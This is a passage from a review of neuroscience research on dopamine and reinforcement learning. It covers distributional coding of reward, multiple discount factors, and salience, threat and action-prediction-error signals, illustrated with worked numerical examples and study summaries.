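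Jeong and colleagues concluded in 2022 that their data ruled out TD models with conventional states, but that they could not rule out every possible set of states, which made TD models as a class "currently unfalsifiable". The Transmitter essay develops this complaint by treating TD learning as a family of models that can work very differently. If one model's success supports the whole family, but the failure of every known model does not count against it, no experiment can refute the theory. Researchers have modified TD learning to explain dopamine that climbs steadily towards a reward, whereas Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, link such ramps to short gaps between trials.

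Refuting a model that uses one set of states does not refute the idea that animals learn by comparing successive predictions. The freedom to choose states is a serious problem only if researchers choose them after seeing the data. In the experiments by Starkweather and colleagues, the structure of the task determined the states, so the recordings could have contradicted the model.

Qian's network is a stricter test because nobody specifies its states by hand. It succeeded in Qian's experiment, but when Jeong's group applied the same kind of network to their own experiment, it did not reproduce the difference in relearning between the first two groups of mice. ANCCR has some of the same flexibility. It has 12 parameters, and its supporters added generalisation between cues after the original version failed.

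Longer training could test that addition. In Jeong's experiments, generalisation slowed the loss of responding to A but did not prevent it. If the same happens in Qian's task, the mice that receive extra water after odour C should eventually lose much of their dopamine response to A, as the other group did. The TD model with beliefs predicts that the difference between the groups will last.

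## Distributions of predicted reward

The TD learners described so far give each state a single value, the average of the discounted rewards that might follow it, which leaves out how much those rewards vary. If one odour always brings 4 microlitres of water and another brings 2 or 6 with equal probability, a TD learner gives both odours the same value. A mouse that needed at least 5 microlitres should choose the second odour, but it couldn't tell that from the values.

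In distributional reinforcement learning, which computer scientists developed mainly in the 2010s, a program learns several predictions for each state that together describe how likely each amount of reward is. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports that this can double or more than double the performance of deep-learning systems, partly because a network that predicts the whole distribution forms more useful internal representations. The paper proposes that dopamine neurons support the same kind of learning.

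### Learning at unequal rates

Ordinary TD learning corrects a prediction at the same rate α whether the error is positive or negative. In the distributional version, each predictor has two rates:

V ← V + α⁺δ if δ is positive

V ← V + α⁻δ if δ is negative

Take a cue that brings a reward of 1 or 0 at even odds, and a predictor with α⁺ = 0.08 and α⁻ = 0.02. If its prediction is 0.5, a reward raises it by 0.04 and a missing reward lowers it by only 0.01, so it tends to climb. At 0.8, a reward adds 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 and a missing reward removes 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, so on average the prediction stays there. It settles where the two corrections balance:

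α⁺(1 − V) = α⁻V, which gives V = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

| α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻) | Prediction when the reward is 1 or 0 at even odds | Error if a reward of 0.5 then arrives | Prediction when the reward is always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

A predictor that settles above the average is called optimistic, and one that settles below it is called pessimistic. The same reward of 0.5 produces a positive prediction error in the pessimistic predictor and a negative one in the optimistic predictor. When the reward is certain, all three predictions are equal, so the spread among them shows how variable the reward is.

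Each of these predictions is an expectile of the reward distribution. If X is the reward and τ is a number between 0 and 1, the τ-expectile is the value e for which

τ × (average excess of X over e) = (1 − τ) × (average shortfall of X below e)

The excess counts as 0 when X is below e, and the shortfall counts as 0 when X is above e. With τ at 0.5, the average excess equals the average shortfall, so e is the mean. With τ at 0.8, the average shortfall is four times the average excess. A predictor learns the expectile whose τ is α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻), and the full set of expectiles determines the distribution. If the size of each correction depends only on the sign of the error, the predictors learn quantiles instead, such as the median.

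The method also works for rewards several steps away. Each predictor compares its prediction with the reward plus a discounted prediction drawn at random from those for the next state.

### Optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons

Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in Eshel and colleagues' published recordings of tagged VTA dopamine neurons. In one task, mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 neurons, they estimated the reversal point, the amount at which the neuron's response changed from a decrease in firing to an increase. If a neuron signals the reward minus a prediction, its reversal point equals that prediction, and under ordinary TD learning all the neurons should have the same reversal point.

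The lowest reversal points fell between the two smallest reward amounts, and the highest fell between the two largest. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it. The researchers measured these responses from 200 to 600 milliseconds after the reward, excluding the initial burst, which was positive for every amount.

They also measured how steeply each neuron's firing changed with reward above and below its reversal point. These two slopes correspond to α⁺ and α⁻. Neurons with relatively steep responses to positive errors had higher reversal points, as distributional learning predicts.

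In another task, odours signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of water. Of 31 neurons, ten were significantly optimistic, responding to the 50 per cent odour almost as they did to the 90 per cent one, and nine were significantly pessimistic. Chance would produce about three such neurons in total. Presumed GABA neurons in the VTA, which supply the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract from the reward, also ranged from optimistic to pessimistic.

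The researchers then tried to recover the distribution of water amounts. They treated each neuron's reversal point and ratio of slopes as one expectile and searched for the distribution that best fitted all 40. The fitted distribution had several of the actual distribution's peaks. The same method could not recover these peaks from simulated neurons that followed ordinary TD learning. The calculation uses two measurements from every neuron, and the experiment does not show that the brain performs it.

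### Could noise or different inputs explain the spread?

Random noise would make the estimated reversal points differ between neurons even if the true ones were identical. To test whether noise alone explained the differences, Dabney and colleagues estimated each neuron's reversal point separately in each half of the trials. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.58 across neurons, so the differences were partly stable.

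Stable differences between neurons could also arise because the researchers recorded most neurons in different sessions, and a mouse may expect more water on some days than on others. But a neuron's optimism was unrelated to how much the mouse licked, and optimistic and pessimistic neurons occurred in the same animal. In the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired above baseline for 5 microlitres of water and another 5 fired below baseline.

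It is harder to rule out that all the neurons share one prediction but differ in how strongly they respond to positive and negative errors. In the researchers' simulations, such neurons could appear to have different reversal points, but they could not reproduce the link between slopes and reversal points. Much of the case for separate predictions therefore depends on that link. Fitting straight lines to responses that level off for large rewards can create the link artificially, but it remained when Dabney and colleagues fitted curves that level off.

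The slopes may also differ for reasons other than learning rates. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* presents a model in which each neuron rescales reward before comparing it with a prediction. If the rescaling differs between neurons, the model produces similar asymmetries and reversal points. The brain would still have a distributional code, but it would come from the differences in rescaling.

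Dopamine neurons also differ in their inputs and targets. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues found that separate sets of neurons in mice represented sounds, movements and rewards differently, so some of the variation among neurons may be unrelated to predicting reward.

*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports the same link between predictions and asymmetries in the monkey anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. This makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to one set of mouse data. The monkey neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. That result tests the learning process the theory proposes, whereas the mouse recordings mainly tested the end result of that process.

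### Variable rewards in the striatum

If dopamine neurons carry errors for many predictions, the striatum should store those predictions. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, tested this in mice with two odours for each of three outcomes: no water, 4 microlitres every time, or 2 or 6 microlitres with equal probability. The mice licked equally for the fixed and variable odours, and their facial movements, pupils and running did not reliably differ between the two. Movement and average value are therefore unlikely to explain differences in the striatum between the fixed and variable odours.

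Lowet and colleagues recorded 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice. In the second before the water came, two variable odours or two fixed odours evoked more similar patterns of activity than a variable odour and a fixed one did. A classifier trained to tell one fixed odour from one variable odour also distinguished the other pair better than chance, so the striatum represented variability itself as well as the particular odours. This information was spread across the population, and fewer single neurons tracked variance than the researchers expected from the neurons' responses to odours alone.

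To test whether dopamine was necessary, the researchers injected a toxin into the lateral accumbens on one side of the brain before training, killing dopamine neurons that supply it. In five mice, the striatum on that side still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odours, but it distinguished odours predicting fixed rewards from those predicting variable rewards less well than the healthy side did. This supports a role for dopamine in learning the distribution, but the preserved response to rewarded odours is hard to reconcile with the standard view that dopamine drives learning of average value. The toxin may have spared enough dopamine neurons for that learning, or information learned on the healthy side may have reached the injected side.

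Lowet and colleagues propose that D1 neurons hold mostly optimistic predictions and D2 neurons mostly pessimistic ones, because D1 neurons learn more from positive errors and D2 neurons more from negative errors. For the variable odour, the expectile with τ = 0.8 is 5.2 microlitres and the one with τ = 0.2 is 2.8, while both are 4 for the fixed odour. D1 neurons should therefore predict more reward for the variable odour than for the fixed one, and D2 neurons should predict less. D2 neurons fire less when they predict more reward.

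Calcium imaging of 945 D1 neurons and 1,106 D2 neurons matched this prediction. In D1 neurons, the response to the unrewarded odour differed more from the response to the variable odour than from the response to the fixed odour. D2 neurons showed the opposite pattern. The researchers also used light to activate or silence each type of neuron while mice waited for water, and their model predicted the changes in licking better than most alternatives.

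The model fitted the data about as well with quantiles in place of expectiles. An earlier conference abstract, *A striatal probabilistic population code for reward underlies distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), had favoured a third code. The evidence that the striatum represents a distribution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so with expectiles.

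The wiring is another difficulty, because a predictor can stay optimistic only if it learns mainly from optimistic errors, and dopamine spreads past many synapses. In simulations by Dabney and colleagues, the distributional code survived some mixing of the errors but disappeared when every predictor received all of them equally. Lowet and colleagues suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons could form loops with D1 and D2 neurons. Matias (2025) argues in *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* that even neurons with widespread axons could support distributional learning.

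### Many discount factors

A single value also mixes up the size of a reward and its delay. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.5 per second assigns the same value to all three rewards below, but one with a discount factor of 0.9 assigns them different values.

| Expected reward | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Second value divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in one second | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
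| 2 in two seconds | 0.5 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| 4 in three seconds | 0.5 | 2.92 | 5.83 |

The ratio in the last column is 1.8 raised to the power of the delay, whatever the size of the reward. A learner can therefore work out the delay from the two neurons' values, and then the size of the reward from either value. With enough discount factors, a learner can recover the expected reward at each future moment, even if there are several rewards.

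Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for such a range of discount factors in mice. Four odours signalled water after delays of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 and 9.375 seconds, respectively. Among 50 tagged dopamine neurons, some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. The discount factors varied widely, with a mean of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21.

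Masset and colleagues estimated each neuron's discount factor from half the trials and used it to decode the delay from the neurons' responses on the other half. The decoded delays were close to the real ones, but much less close when the researchers shuffled the neurons' responses. For the three longer delays, the method did better than a model with a single discount factor, but for the shortest it did not.

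Different discount factors also explain why dopamine neurons fired differently as mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. Of 90 neurons, 53 increased their firing as the mice got closer, 32 decreased it, and 5 showed no clear trend. The discounting term in the continuous TD error, (ln γ)V, becomes more negative as the value rises. If γ is close to 1, this term is small, and the error increases as the value rises more and more steeply. If γ is low, the term outweighs the rise and the error falls.

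The researchers recorded 43 neurons in both tasks, and the two estimates of each neuron's discount factor correlated at 0.45. They suggest that the discount factor, or at least a neuron's rank among its neighbours, is a property of the cell. But they recorded both tasks on the same day, so the mouse's thirst that day could also have contributed to the correlation.

Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) studied reward size and delay together in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. The experiment is also in Sousa's doctoral thesis, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Some odours predicted the same amount of water after different delays, and another predicted a variable amount after three seconds. Dopamine neurons in mice varied in their discount factors and reversal points. The researchers decoded a map of the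 probability of each combination of amount and delay from 450 milliseconds of activity after an odour.

Sousa and colleagues pooled 43 tagged neurons from six mice and 21 recording sessions, 12 of which yielded only one neuron. Their map therefore shows what such a population could represent, rather than activity recorded in one brain at one moment. The result is still valuable because it came from a group in Lisbon, whereas the studies by Dabney, Lowet and Masset share an author, Naoshige Uchida.

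In Sousa's experiment, discount factors also shifted when the researchers removed the shortest or longest delay. This fits the idea that neurons adjust to the delays that occur so they can use their limited range of firing rates efficiently. It is compatible with Masset's findings if the neurons' discount factors change but stay in roughly the same order.

Discount factors vary partly by brain region. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) describes recordings from three parts of the striatum in rats. Dopamine reflected rewards furthest in the future in the ventral striatum, nearer ones in the dorsomedial striatum and the nearest in the dorsolateral striatum. In the dorsal regions, spontaneous dopamine fluctuations were also faster, and past rewards influenced dopamine over a shorter period.

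A similar pattern appears in monkeys. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* (2020) gives the examples of a neuron in the lower, inner midbrain whose responses fitted a discount factor of 0.66 per task step, and a neuron in the upper, outer midbrain that responded only to the value of the immediate reward.

These differences could arise if the balance of excitation and inhibition, which sets discounting in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, varies from place to place. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) offers another explanation, that stored values fade at different rates across the striatum.

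### Do animals use the distribution?

Having many discount factors could explain why people and animals tend to discount hyperbolically, with each extra second of delay reducing a reward's value by a smaller fraction than the one before. With a single discount factor, the fraction is the same every second. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) showed in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* that many exponential learners with different discount factors can together produce hyperbolic discounting. For example, if the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a reward of 1 after t seconds is the hyperbola 1/(1 + t). Hyperbolic discounting is only indirect evidence for many discount factors, because other mechanisms could produce it.

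Sousa's experiment linked the neural code to behaviour more directly. On trials when the mice began licking earlier, the researchers decoded a shorter delay from dopamine activity. Mice may use this timing information to decide when to lick, or a third factor, such as alertness, may affect both dopamine and licking.

Evidence that animals use the distribution of reward sizes is weaker. The mice in Lowet's experiment licked equally for fixed and variable rewards, but they had no reason to do otherwise, because the water came whatever they did. The distribution might also be useful mainly for learning, as it is in artificial networks. In Lowet's mice, the side of the striatum that had lost dopamine also represented the odours' identities less accurately, mostly because its responses to odours predicting fixed and variable rewards were harder to tell apart.

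*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) connects expectiles to choices between gambles. It shows that a learner that gives extra weight to negative errors values a gamble the same way as a person in Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion. For a gamble on 1 or 0 at even odds, a learner that corrects its prediction four times as fast after a disappointment settles on 0.2. Learning this way could lead an animal to avoid risk, but a single pessimistic predictor would be enough to produce that behavior, so risk aversion alone is not evidence that the brain stores a whole distribution.

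A stronger test would be to change part of the distribution and observe the animal's choices. Dabney and colleagues suggested using light to activate only dopamine neurons with a particular level of optimism. If the theory is right, this should change the distribution the animal learns, and with it how it responds to risk.

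## Dopamine signals for salience, threat and movement

Optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons would still signal errors about reward. But some dopamine neurons also fire when an animal expects a puff of air in the face, hears a loud noise or turns its body. These responses test the last of the four claims in the prediction-error hypothesis, that dopamine signals only reward prediction errors.

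### Salience and its neighbours

Many researchers describe these responses as signals of salience, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Motivational salience is how much an event matters to the animal, whether the event is good or bad. If a reward is worth +3 and a shock −3, they differ in value but have the same motivational salience. Sensory intensity is the physical strength of an event, such as the loudness of a sound. Surprise is how far the event departs from what the animal expected.

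| Event, for a thirsty mouse | Value | Motivational salience | Sensory intensity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected drop of water | Positive | High | Low | Low |
| Unexpected puff of air | Negative | High | High | High |
| Faint new tone | None | Low | Low | High |
| Loud fan that has run all day | None | Low | High | Low |

Unexpected water is good, important and surprising at the same time, so experiments that use only rewards cannot separate these properties. Researchers also need to test responses to unpleasant and neutral events.

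### Two types of neuron in monkeys

In *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009) recorded 103 presumed dopamine neurons in two monkeys. In some blocks of trials, three pictures signalled a 100, 50 or 0 per cent chance of juice. In other blocks, three different pictures signalled the same chances of an air puff to the face.

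When the monkeys saw the picture that always preceded the air puff, 24 neurons fired less, 38 fired more and 41 showed no significant change. The responses of the 24 neurons to all six pictures were consistent with a single scale of value, with certain juice at the top and the certain puff at the bottom. The 38 neurons fired most for the pictures that predicted certain juice or a certain puff, and less as either outcome became less likely, which fits motivational salience.

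The neurons excited by the puff picture were mostly in the upper, outer part of the SNc, which supplies mainly the dorsal striatum, while those inhibited by it were mostly in the lower, inner SNc and the VTA, which supply mainly the ventral striatum. The excited neurons' responses also correlated with how quickly the monkey looked at a picture, but only after it had learned what the picture predicted. Matsumoto and Hikosaka suggest that these neurons help the animal turn towards anything important.

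Only 11 neurons fired more when the puff itself came without warning, while 47 fired less. Neurons that signal prediction errors respond when an expected outcome fails to arrive, but the excited neurons did not. Matsumoto and Hikosaka therefore limited the salience interpretation to the pictures. They also identified the neurons by their electrical properties, a method that can include other cell types, as Ungless and colleagues found. Some tagged dopamine neurons in mice do fire more after an air puff, though, so misidentified cells are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010), in *Dopamine in motivational control*, proposed that dopamine neurons come in several types, each with its own brain network and role in motivation.

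### An early response to almost anything

Wolfram Schultz and others have defended the value account by dividing the dopamine response into two parts. For about the first tenth of a second, the neurons respond because something has happened, and they respond more strongly if the event is intense or resembles a reward. Once the brain has identified the event, their firing reflects its value.

Suppose an air puff raises a neuron's firing by 8 spikes per second for the first 100 milliseconds and lowers it by 4 for the next 100. The average over both periods is an increase of 2 spikes per second, so the unpleasant puff seems to excite the neuron. The responses to water that Dabney and colleagues analysed also began with an unselective burst.

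More recent measurements of dopamine release show a similar sequence. In *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum*, Furuyama, Ono and colleagues (2026) found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens fell during loud noise in every animal, but in some it first rose briefly as the noise began.

This defence is less convincing for the monkey neurons that fired more for the picture that predicted a puff. Their response shrank as the puff became less likely, but a response to the mere appearance of a picture should not depend on what the picture predicts.

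### Perceived salience in the nucleus accumbens

A stronger challenge comes from the accumbens, where reward prediction errors are usually clearest. In *Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived saliency*, Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2021) first trained mice to poke their noses into a hole for sucrose when they heard a sound. Dopamine followed the usual pattern, with the response to the sound growing and the response to the sucrose shrinking. The mice then learned to poke after a different sound to prevent or end a series of foot shocks. Each shock raised dopamine, and the rise grew as the mice became better at the task. Dopamine also rose more for stronger shocks and for larger amounts of bitter quinine.

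In another experiment, mice that had learned to poke for sucrose when a sound played received a shock instead. This should have produced a large negative reward prediction error, but dopamine rose. The next time the sound played, the dopamine response to it was larger than before, although the sound now predicted a shock.

Physical strength alone could not explain the results. When the researchers gave 50 mild shocks of 0.3 milliamps, the dopamine response faded to nothing. A shock of 1 milliamp then brought it back, but the new response was no larger than the response to the first mild shock. The researchers explain this with a quantity they call perceived salience:

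perceived salience = intensity × attention

Attention is high when the situation is new. Suppose the mild shock has an intensity of 0.3 and attention starts at 1, which gives a salience of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. After 50 shocks, attention and salience are both close to 0. If the stronger shock, with an intensity of 1, restores attention to only 0.3, its salience is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, the same as that of the first mild shock.

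Some of the evidence is also compatible with reward prediction errors. Dopamine rose when an expected shock did not come, as an error in value should, because no shock is better than the shock the mouse expected. The rise counts against an error that ignores whether events are good or bad, which should fall when any expected event is missing.

The researchers' stimulation experiment separates the two accounts better. Mice that have learned to fear a sound gradually stop freezing if the shocks stop. If dopamine signaled reward prediction error, extra dopamine at the moment of the missing shock should speed this up by making the sound seem safer. Stimulating dopamine axons at that moment instead kept the mice afraid. Coddington and colleagues showed that stronger stimulation can reverse an effect, so this experiment is worth repeating with pulses matched to natural release.

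Other groups have found the opposite response to unpleasant events. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019), in *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, report that activity in dopamine axons in the ventral striatum fell after an air puff, a bitter taste or a missing reward. The location of the axons may explain part of the conflict. *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning*, a 2022 review, describes axons in the lower part of the accumbens that respond to both unpleasant events and rewards, while those in other parts respond mainly to reward.

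Kutlu, Zachry and Melugin (2022) found that a cue that predicted a shock raised accumbens dopamine at first and lowered it below baseline only after extensive training. The mice were already freezing at the cue when the dip appeared. Averaging over many trials could therefore hide the early rise.

In the same study, mice that had heard a tone or seen a light many times without consequence were slower to learn that it predicted a shock, and the familiar cue evoked less dopamine. Raising or lowering dopamine during those early presentations changed how well the mice learned later. An ordinary reward prediction error would be zero at that stage, as in the first stage of sensory preconditioning.

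### Threat in the tail of the striatum

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum is harder to describe as a reward signal. Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, found that dopamine axons there responded more strongly to more novel and more intense events, and did not respond to reward value. An earlier experiment by the same group recorded responses to water in this region, but these shrank when a masking sound covered the noise of the water delivery.

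Watabe-Uchida and Uchida conclude that these neurons signal external threats. Air puffs and loud sounds excited the axons, but a bitter taste and a missing reward did not, so the responses do not fit a general signal of bad outcomes. They do not fit motivational salience either, because water matters a great deal to a thirsty mouse.

To test what the signal does, the researchers let mice choose between two water ports. Mice chose a port more often if dopamine axons in the ventral striatum were stimulated as they drank there, and less often if axons in the tail were stimulated instead. Mice that had lost the dopamine neurons supplying the tail no longer avoided a port that also delivered an air puff. They still avoided a port that gave bitter water or less water, so they had not lost the general ability to learn from bad outcomes.

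A mouse that meets a new object usually approaches it cautiously and quickly retreats, and may keep doing this for more than ten minutes. Mice without these dopamine neurons retreated normally at first but soon stayed near the object for much longer. Because their first retreats were normal, dopamine seems to keep the mouse wary by reinforcing each retreat, rather than simply triggering it.

Watabe-Uchida and Uchida propose that the signal is a threat prediction error, the threat received minus the threat predicted. The dopamine response to an air puff shrinks when the mouse expects the puff, but dopamine does not dip when an expected puff is omitted. Dopamine also rises in response to new things before the mouse knows whether they are dangerous. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida argue that this bias is useful because a mouse that assumes danger and is slow to forget it is less likely to be eaten.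 But an error that never turns negative cannot lower a prediction of threat that was too high, so some other process would have to do that.

Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024), a separate group, reported at a conference that these neurons carry an aversive prediction error and that mice need them while learning to fear a cue. Furuyama and colleagues also found that loud noise raised dopamine in the tail and lowered it in the accumbens.

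### Movement without reward

Many dopamine neurons also fire just before or during a movement, especially those that supply the dorsal striatum. This activity may start the movement or make it more vigorous, but the evidence is mixed. In *Inhibitory Pedunculopontine Neurons Gate Dopamine-Mediated Motor Actions of Unsigned Valence* (2023), inhibiting dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra delayed actions, whether the animals were working for a reward or avoiding a shock. But experiments that increased dopamine from the substantia nigra pars compacta by a natural amount neither started movements nor strengthened those already under way. Animals may need some dopamine to begin an action, but not a burst each time.

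In 2023 Jeffrey Markowitz, Sandeep Robert Datta and colleagues measured dopamine in the outer dorsal striatum of mice moving freely without a task or reward. A computer divided the mice's behaviour into units lasting less than a second. Dopamine pulses accompanied the start of these units, and their size depended on how predictable each unit was from the one before. Stimulating dopamine at natural levels during a particular unit made the mice repeat that unit more often, so the dopamine that accompanies a movement can act as a teaching signal even without a reward.

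Dopamine also fluctuates when mice sit still. In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, Nicolas Tritsch of McGill University describes fluctuations large enough to overshadow the response to a reward. He argues that neurons in the striatum would have difficulty learning about reward from changes in dopamine alone.

In songbirds, dopamine error signals can reflect how well the bird sings. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in zebra finches while distorting the sound of one syllable some of the times the bird sang it. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when the syllable was undistorted. The bird received no food or water for singing well. The result still fits the TD equation if r is the bird's internal judgement of how closely the sound matches the song it is aiming for.

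The outcomes that count as success also depend on the situation. The Transmitter describes later work from Goldberg's group in which a male's dopamine neurons stopped responding to water and to his own song while a female was answering him, and responded to her calls instead.

### Action prediction error

Some movement signals may be errors that do not involve reward at all. An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes and the action it was expected to take in that situation:

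δₐ = a − A(s)

A(s) ← A(s) + εδₐ

Here a is 1 for the action just taken, A(s) is how strongly situation s already predicts that action, and ε is a learning rate. Suppose a mouse goes left whenever it hears a high tone, and ε is 0.2.

| Repetition | Strength before | Error | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2nd | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3rd | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 10th | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.89 |

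The error shrinks with repetition, whether or not moving left brings water. If an unfamiliar sound replaces the tone, the strength for that sound is 0, so moving left produces an error of 1 again.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this error in the tail of the striatum. Mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and went to a left or right port for water, depending on the sound. Destroying the tail of the striatum before training made mice learn more slowly and reach lower accuracy. Destroying only the dopamine neurons that supply it had a similar effect.

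Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned away from the side of the brain being recorded. This rise shrank as the mice learned, and changes in speed and turning angle did not account for the decline. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same turn evoked more dopamine. Larger or missing rewards did not significantly change dopamine in the tail, but they changed it in the ventral striatum in the way expected of a reward prediction error.

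The researchers then stimulated dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum while mice were at the central port, on trials whose sound called for a turn away from the stimulated side. Over the session, the mice became more likely to turn that way. The stimulation did not affect the choice on the same trial, so it seems to have strengthened the habit rather than directly caused the turn. Stimulation at the outcome had no effect. Without stimulation, mice were more likely to repeat a choice, and to follow a more similar path, after a larger natural dopamine response.

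This action error cannot teach the task by itself. An untrained mouse goes left and right equally often after the high tone. With ε at 0.01, the value in most of the researchers' simulations, 50 turns each way raise the habit strength for both sides to 0.39, so the side with water has no advantage. But if reward errors have already taught the mouse to go left on 70 of 100 trials, the strength rises to 0.51 for left and only 0.26 for right. The habit then adds to the correct preference. In simulations, a learner with only action errors stayed at chance, one with only reward errors learned, and one with both learned fastest.

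Consistent with this account, silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but affected choices more and more once a mouse was right on over 65 per cent of trials. The reward system could therefore find the correct action, which the tail could then store as a habit.

There are two reasons for caution about these recordings. A model based on sounds, movements and outcomes explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in tail dopamine over a whole session, compared with 31 per cent in the ventral striatum, although long idle periods probably lowered both figures. The researchers also excluded eight mice whose recordings showed responses to reward, because they judged that the fibres had missed the tail. Microscopy confirmed this in the six they examined.

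### Threat and movement in the same region

Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum should make mice avoid whatever came before it if the dopamine signals threats, and repeat the action they just took if it signals action prediction errors. Menegas and colleagues found avoidance, while Greenstreet and colleagues found repetition and no sign of avoidance, even when they stimulated with stronger light. But in Greenstreet's mice, dopamine at the recording sites that responded to turns also responded to a looming shadow.

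The results may conflict because the tail receives two kinds of dopamine axon. Recent genetic studies divide the neurons that supply it into a group that expresses *Vglut2* and responds to threats, and a group that expresses *Anxa1* and responds when the animal speeds up. Experiments that stimulated the two groups in different proportions might get opposite results. Stimulating each group separately in the same choice task would test this.

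Dopamine neurons therefore differ in location, target and gene expression, and these divisions only partly overlap. Their inputs differ too. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida traced the inputs to dopamine neurons with eight different targets. The neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum received few connections from the ventral striatum, a major source for the other seven groups, and relatively more from areas such as the subthalamic nucleus.

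### Many partial reward errors

Dopamine neurons that respond to different things may still perform similar computations. In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues reported that VTA dopamine neurons differed in what they responded to as mice made decisions in a virtual maze, with some responding to visual cues and others to movement. Their responses to reward were more alike.

Daw, Sagiv and colleagues (2022), in *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*, explain the differences among dopamine neurons by giving each neuron information about only part of the state. In an ordinary TD learner, the value of a state can be a sum of contributions from its features, such as the mouse's position and the cues on the walls. In their model, each neuron computes an error from only one or a few of these features, but all the neurons receive the reward signal.

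Suppose a cue on the wall is worth 0.3, the mouse's position is worth 0.5, and there is no discounting. When the cue appears, the neuron for cues has an error of 0.3 and the neuron for position has an error of 0. If a reward of 1 then arrives and each neuron receives half of it, their errors are 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. These add up to 0.2, which is the ordinary reward prediction error, 1 − (0.3 + 0.5). A neuron that responds to a cue or a movement could be computing a small part of one reward prediction error.

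The model also accounts for some responses to actions in the SNc. Joshua Dudman, who worked on the learning-rate theory with Coddington, objects that it fits the data only qualitatively. The model is also very flexible, because the modeller can choose which features each neuron receives.

*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* gives more direct evidence of a partial error. Mice in the study turned a wheel in response to a picture that could appear on the left or the right, and some learned to base their choice on only one side. Such a mouse might turn the wheel one way when it saw a picture on the right and the other way when it did not, which worked just as well as using both sides.

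If such a mouse is correct 90 per cent of the time on both sides, it should expect a reward of 0.9 on every trial, and each reward should produce an error of 0.1. But a learner that predicts reward only from the picture it uses would expect 0.9 after a picture on the right and 0 after one on the left, so rewards would produce errors of 0.1 and 1. Dopamine in the outer dorsal striatum followed the second pattern, with large responses to reward after a picture on the left, which the mouse ignored.

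Stimulation experiments supported this interpretation. In one-sided mice, activating dopamine axons after incorrect choices changed later choices only for the side the mouse used. Giving extra water after mistakes changed choices on all kinds of trial, including those without a picture. The researchers' model reproduced this difference only when each set of inputs had its own error. Their model goes further than that of Daw and colleagues, in which the partial errors combine into a single reward error that trains every synapse.

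### Telling partial errors from separate signals

A dopamine neuron's response to a movement or a sound could reflect either a partial reward error or a separate kind of error. Experimenters can help distinguish the two by changing the reward, which should affect the response differently in each case.

| Test | Partial reward errors | Separate signals |
|---|---|---|
| Give an unexpected reward | Every neuron responds | Some neurons do not |
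| Change what a movement earns, but not the movement | The response to the movement changes | An action error stays the same |
| Make a movement less predictable, but not its payoff | The response stays the same | An action error grows |
| Stimulate the neurons | The animal comes to value what came before | It may repeat an action or avoid a threat |

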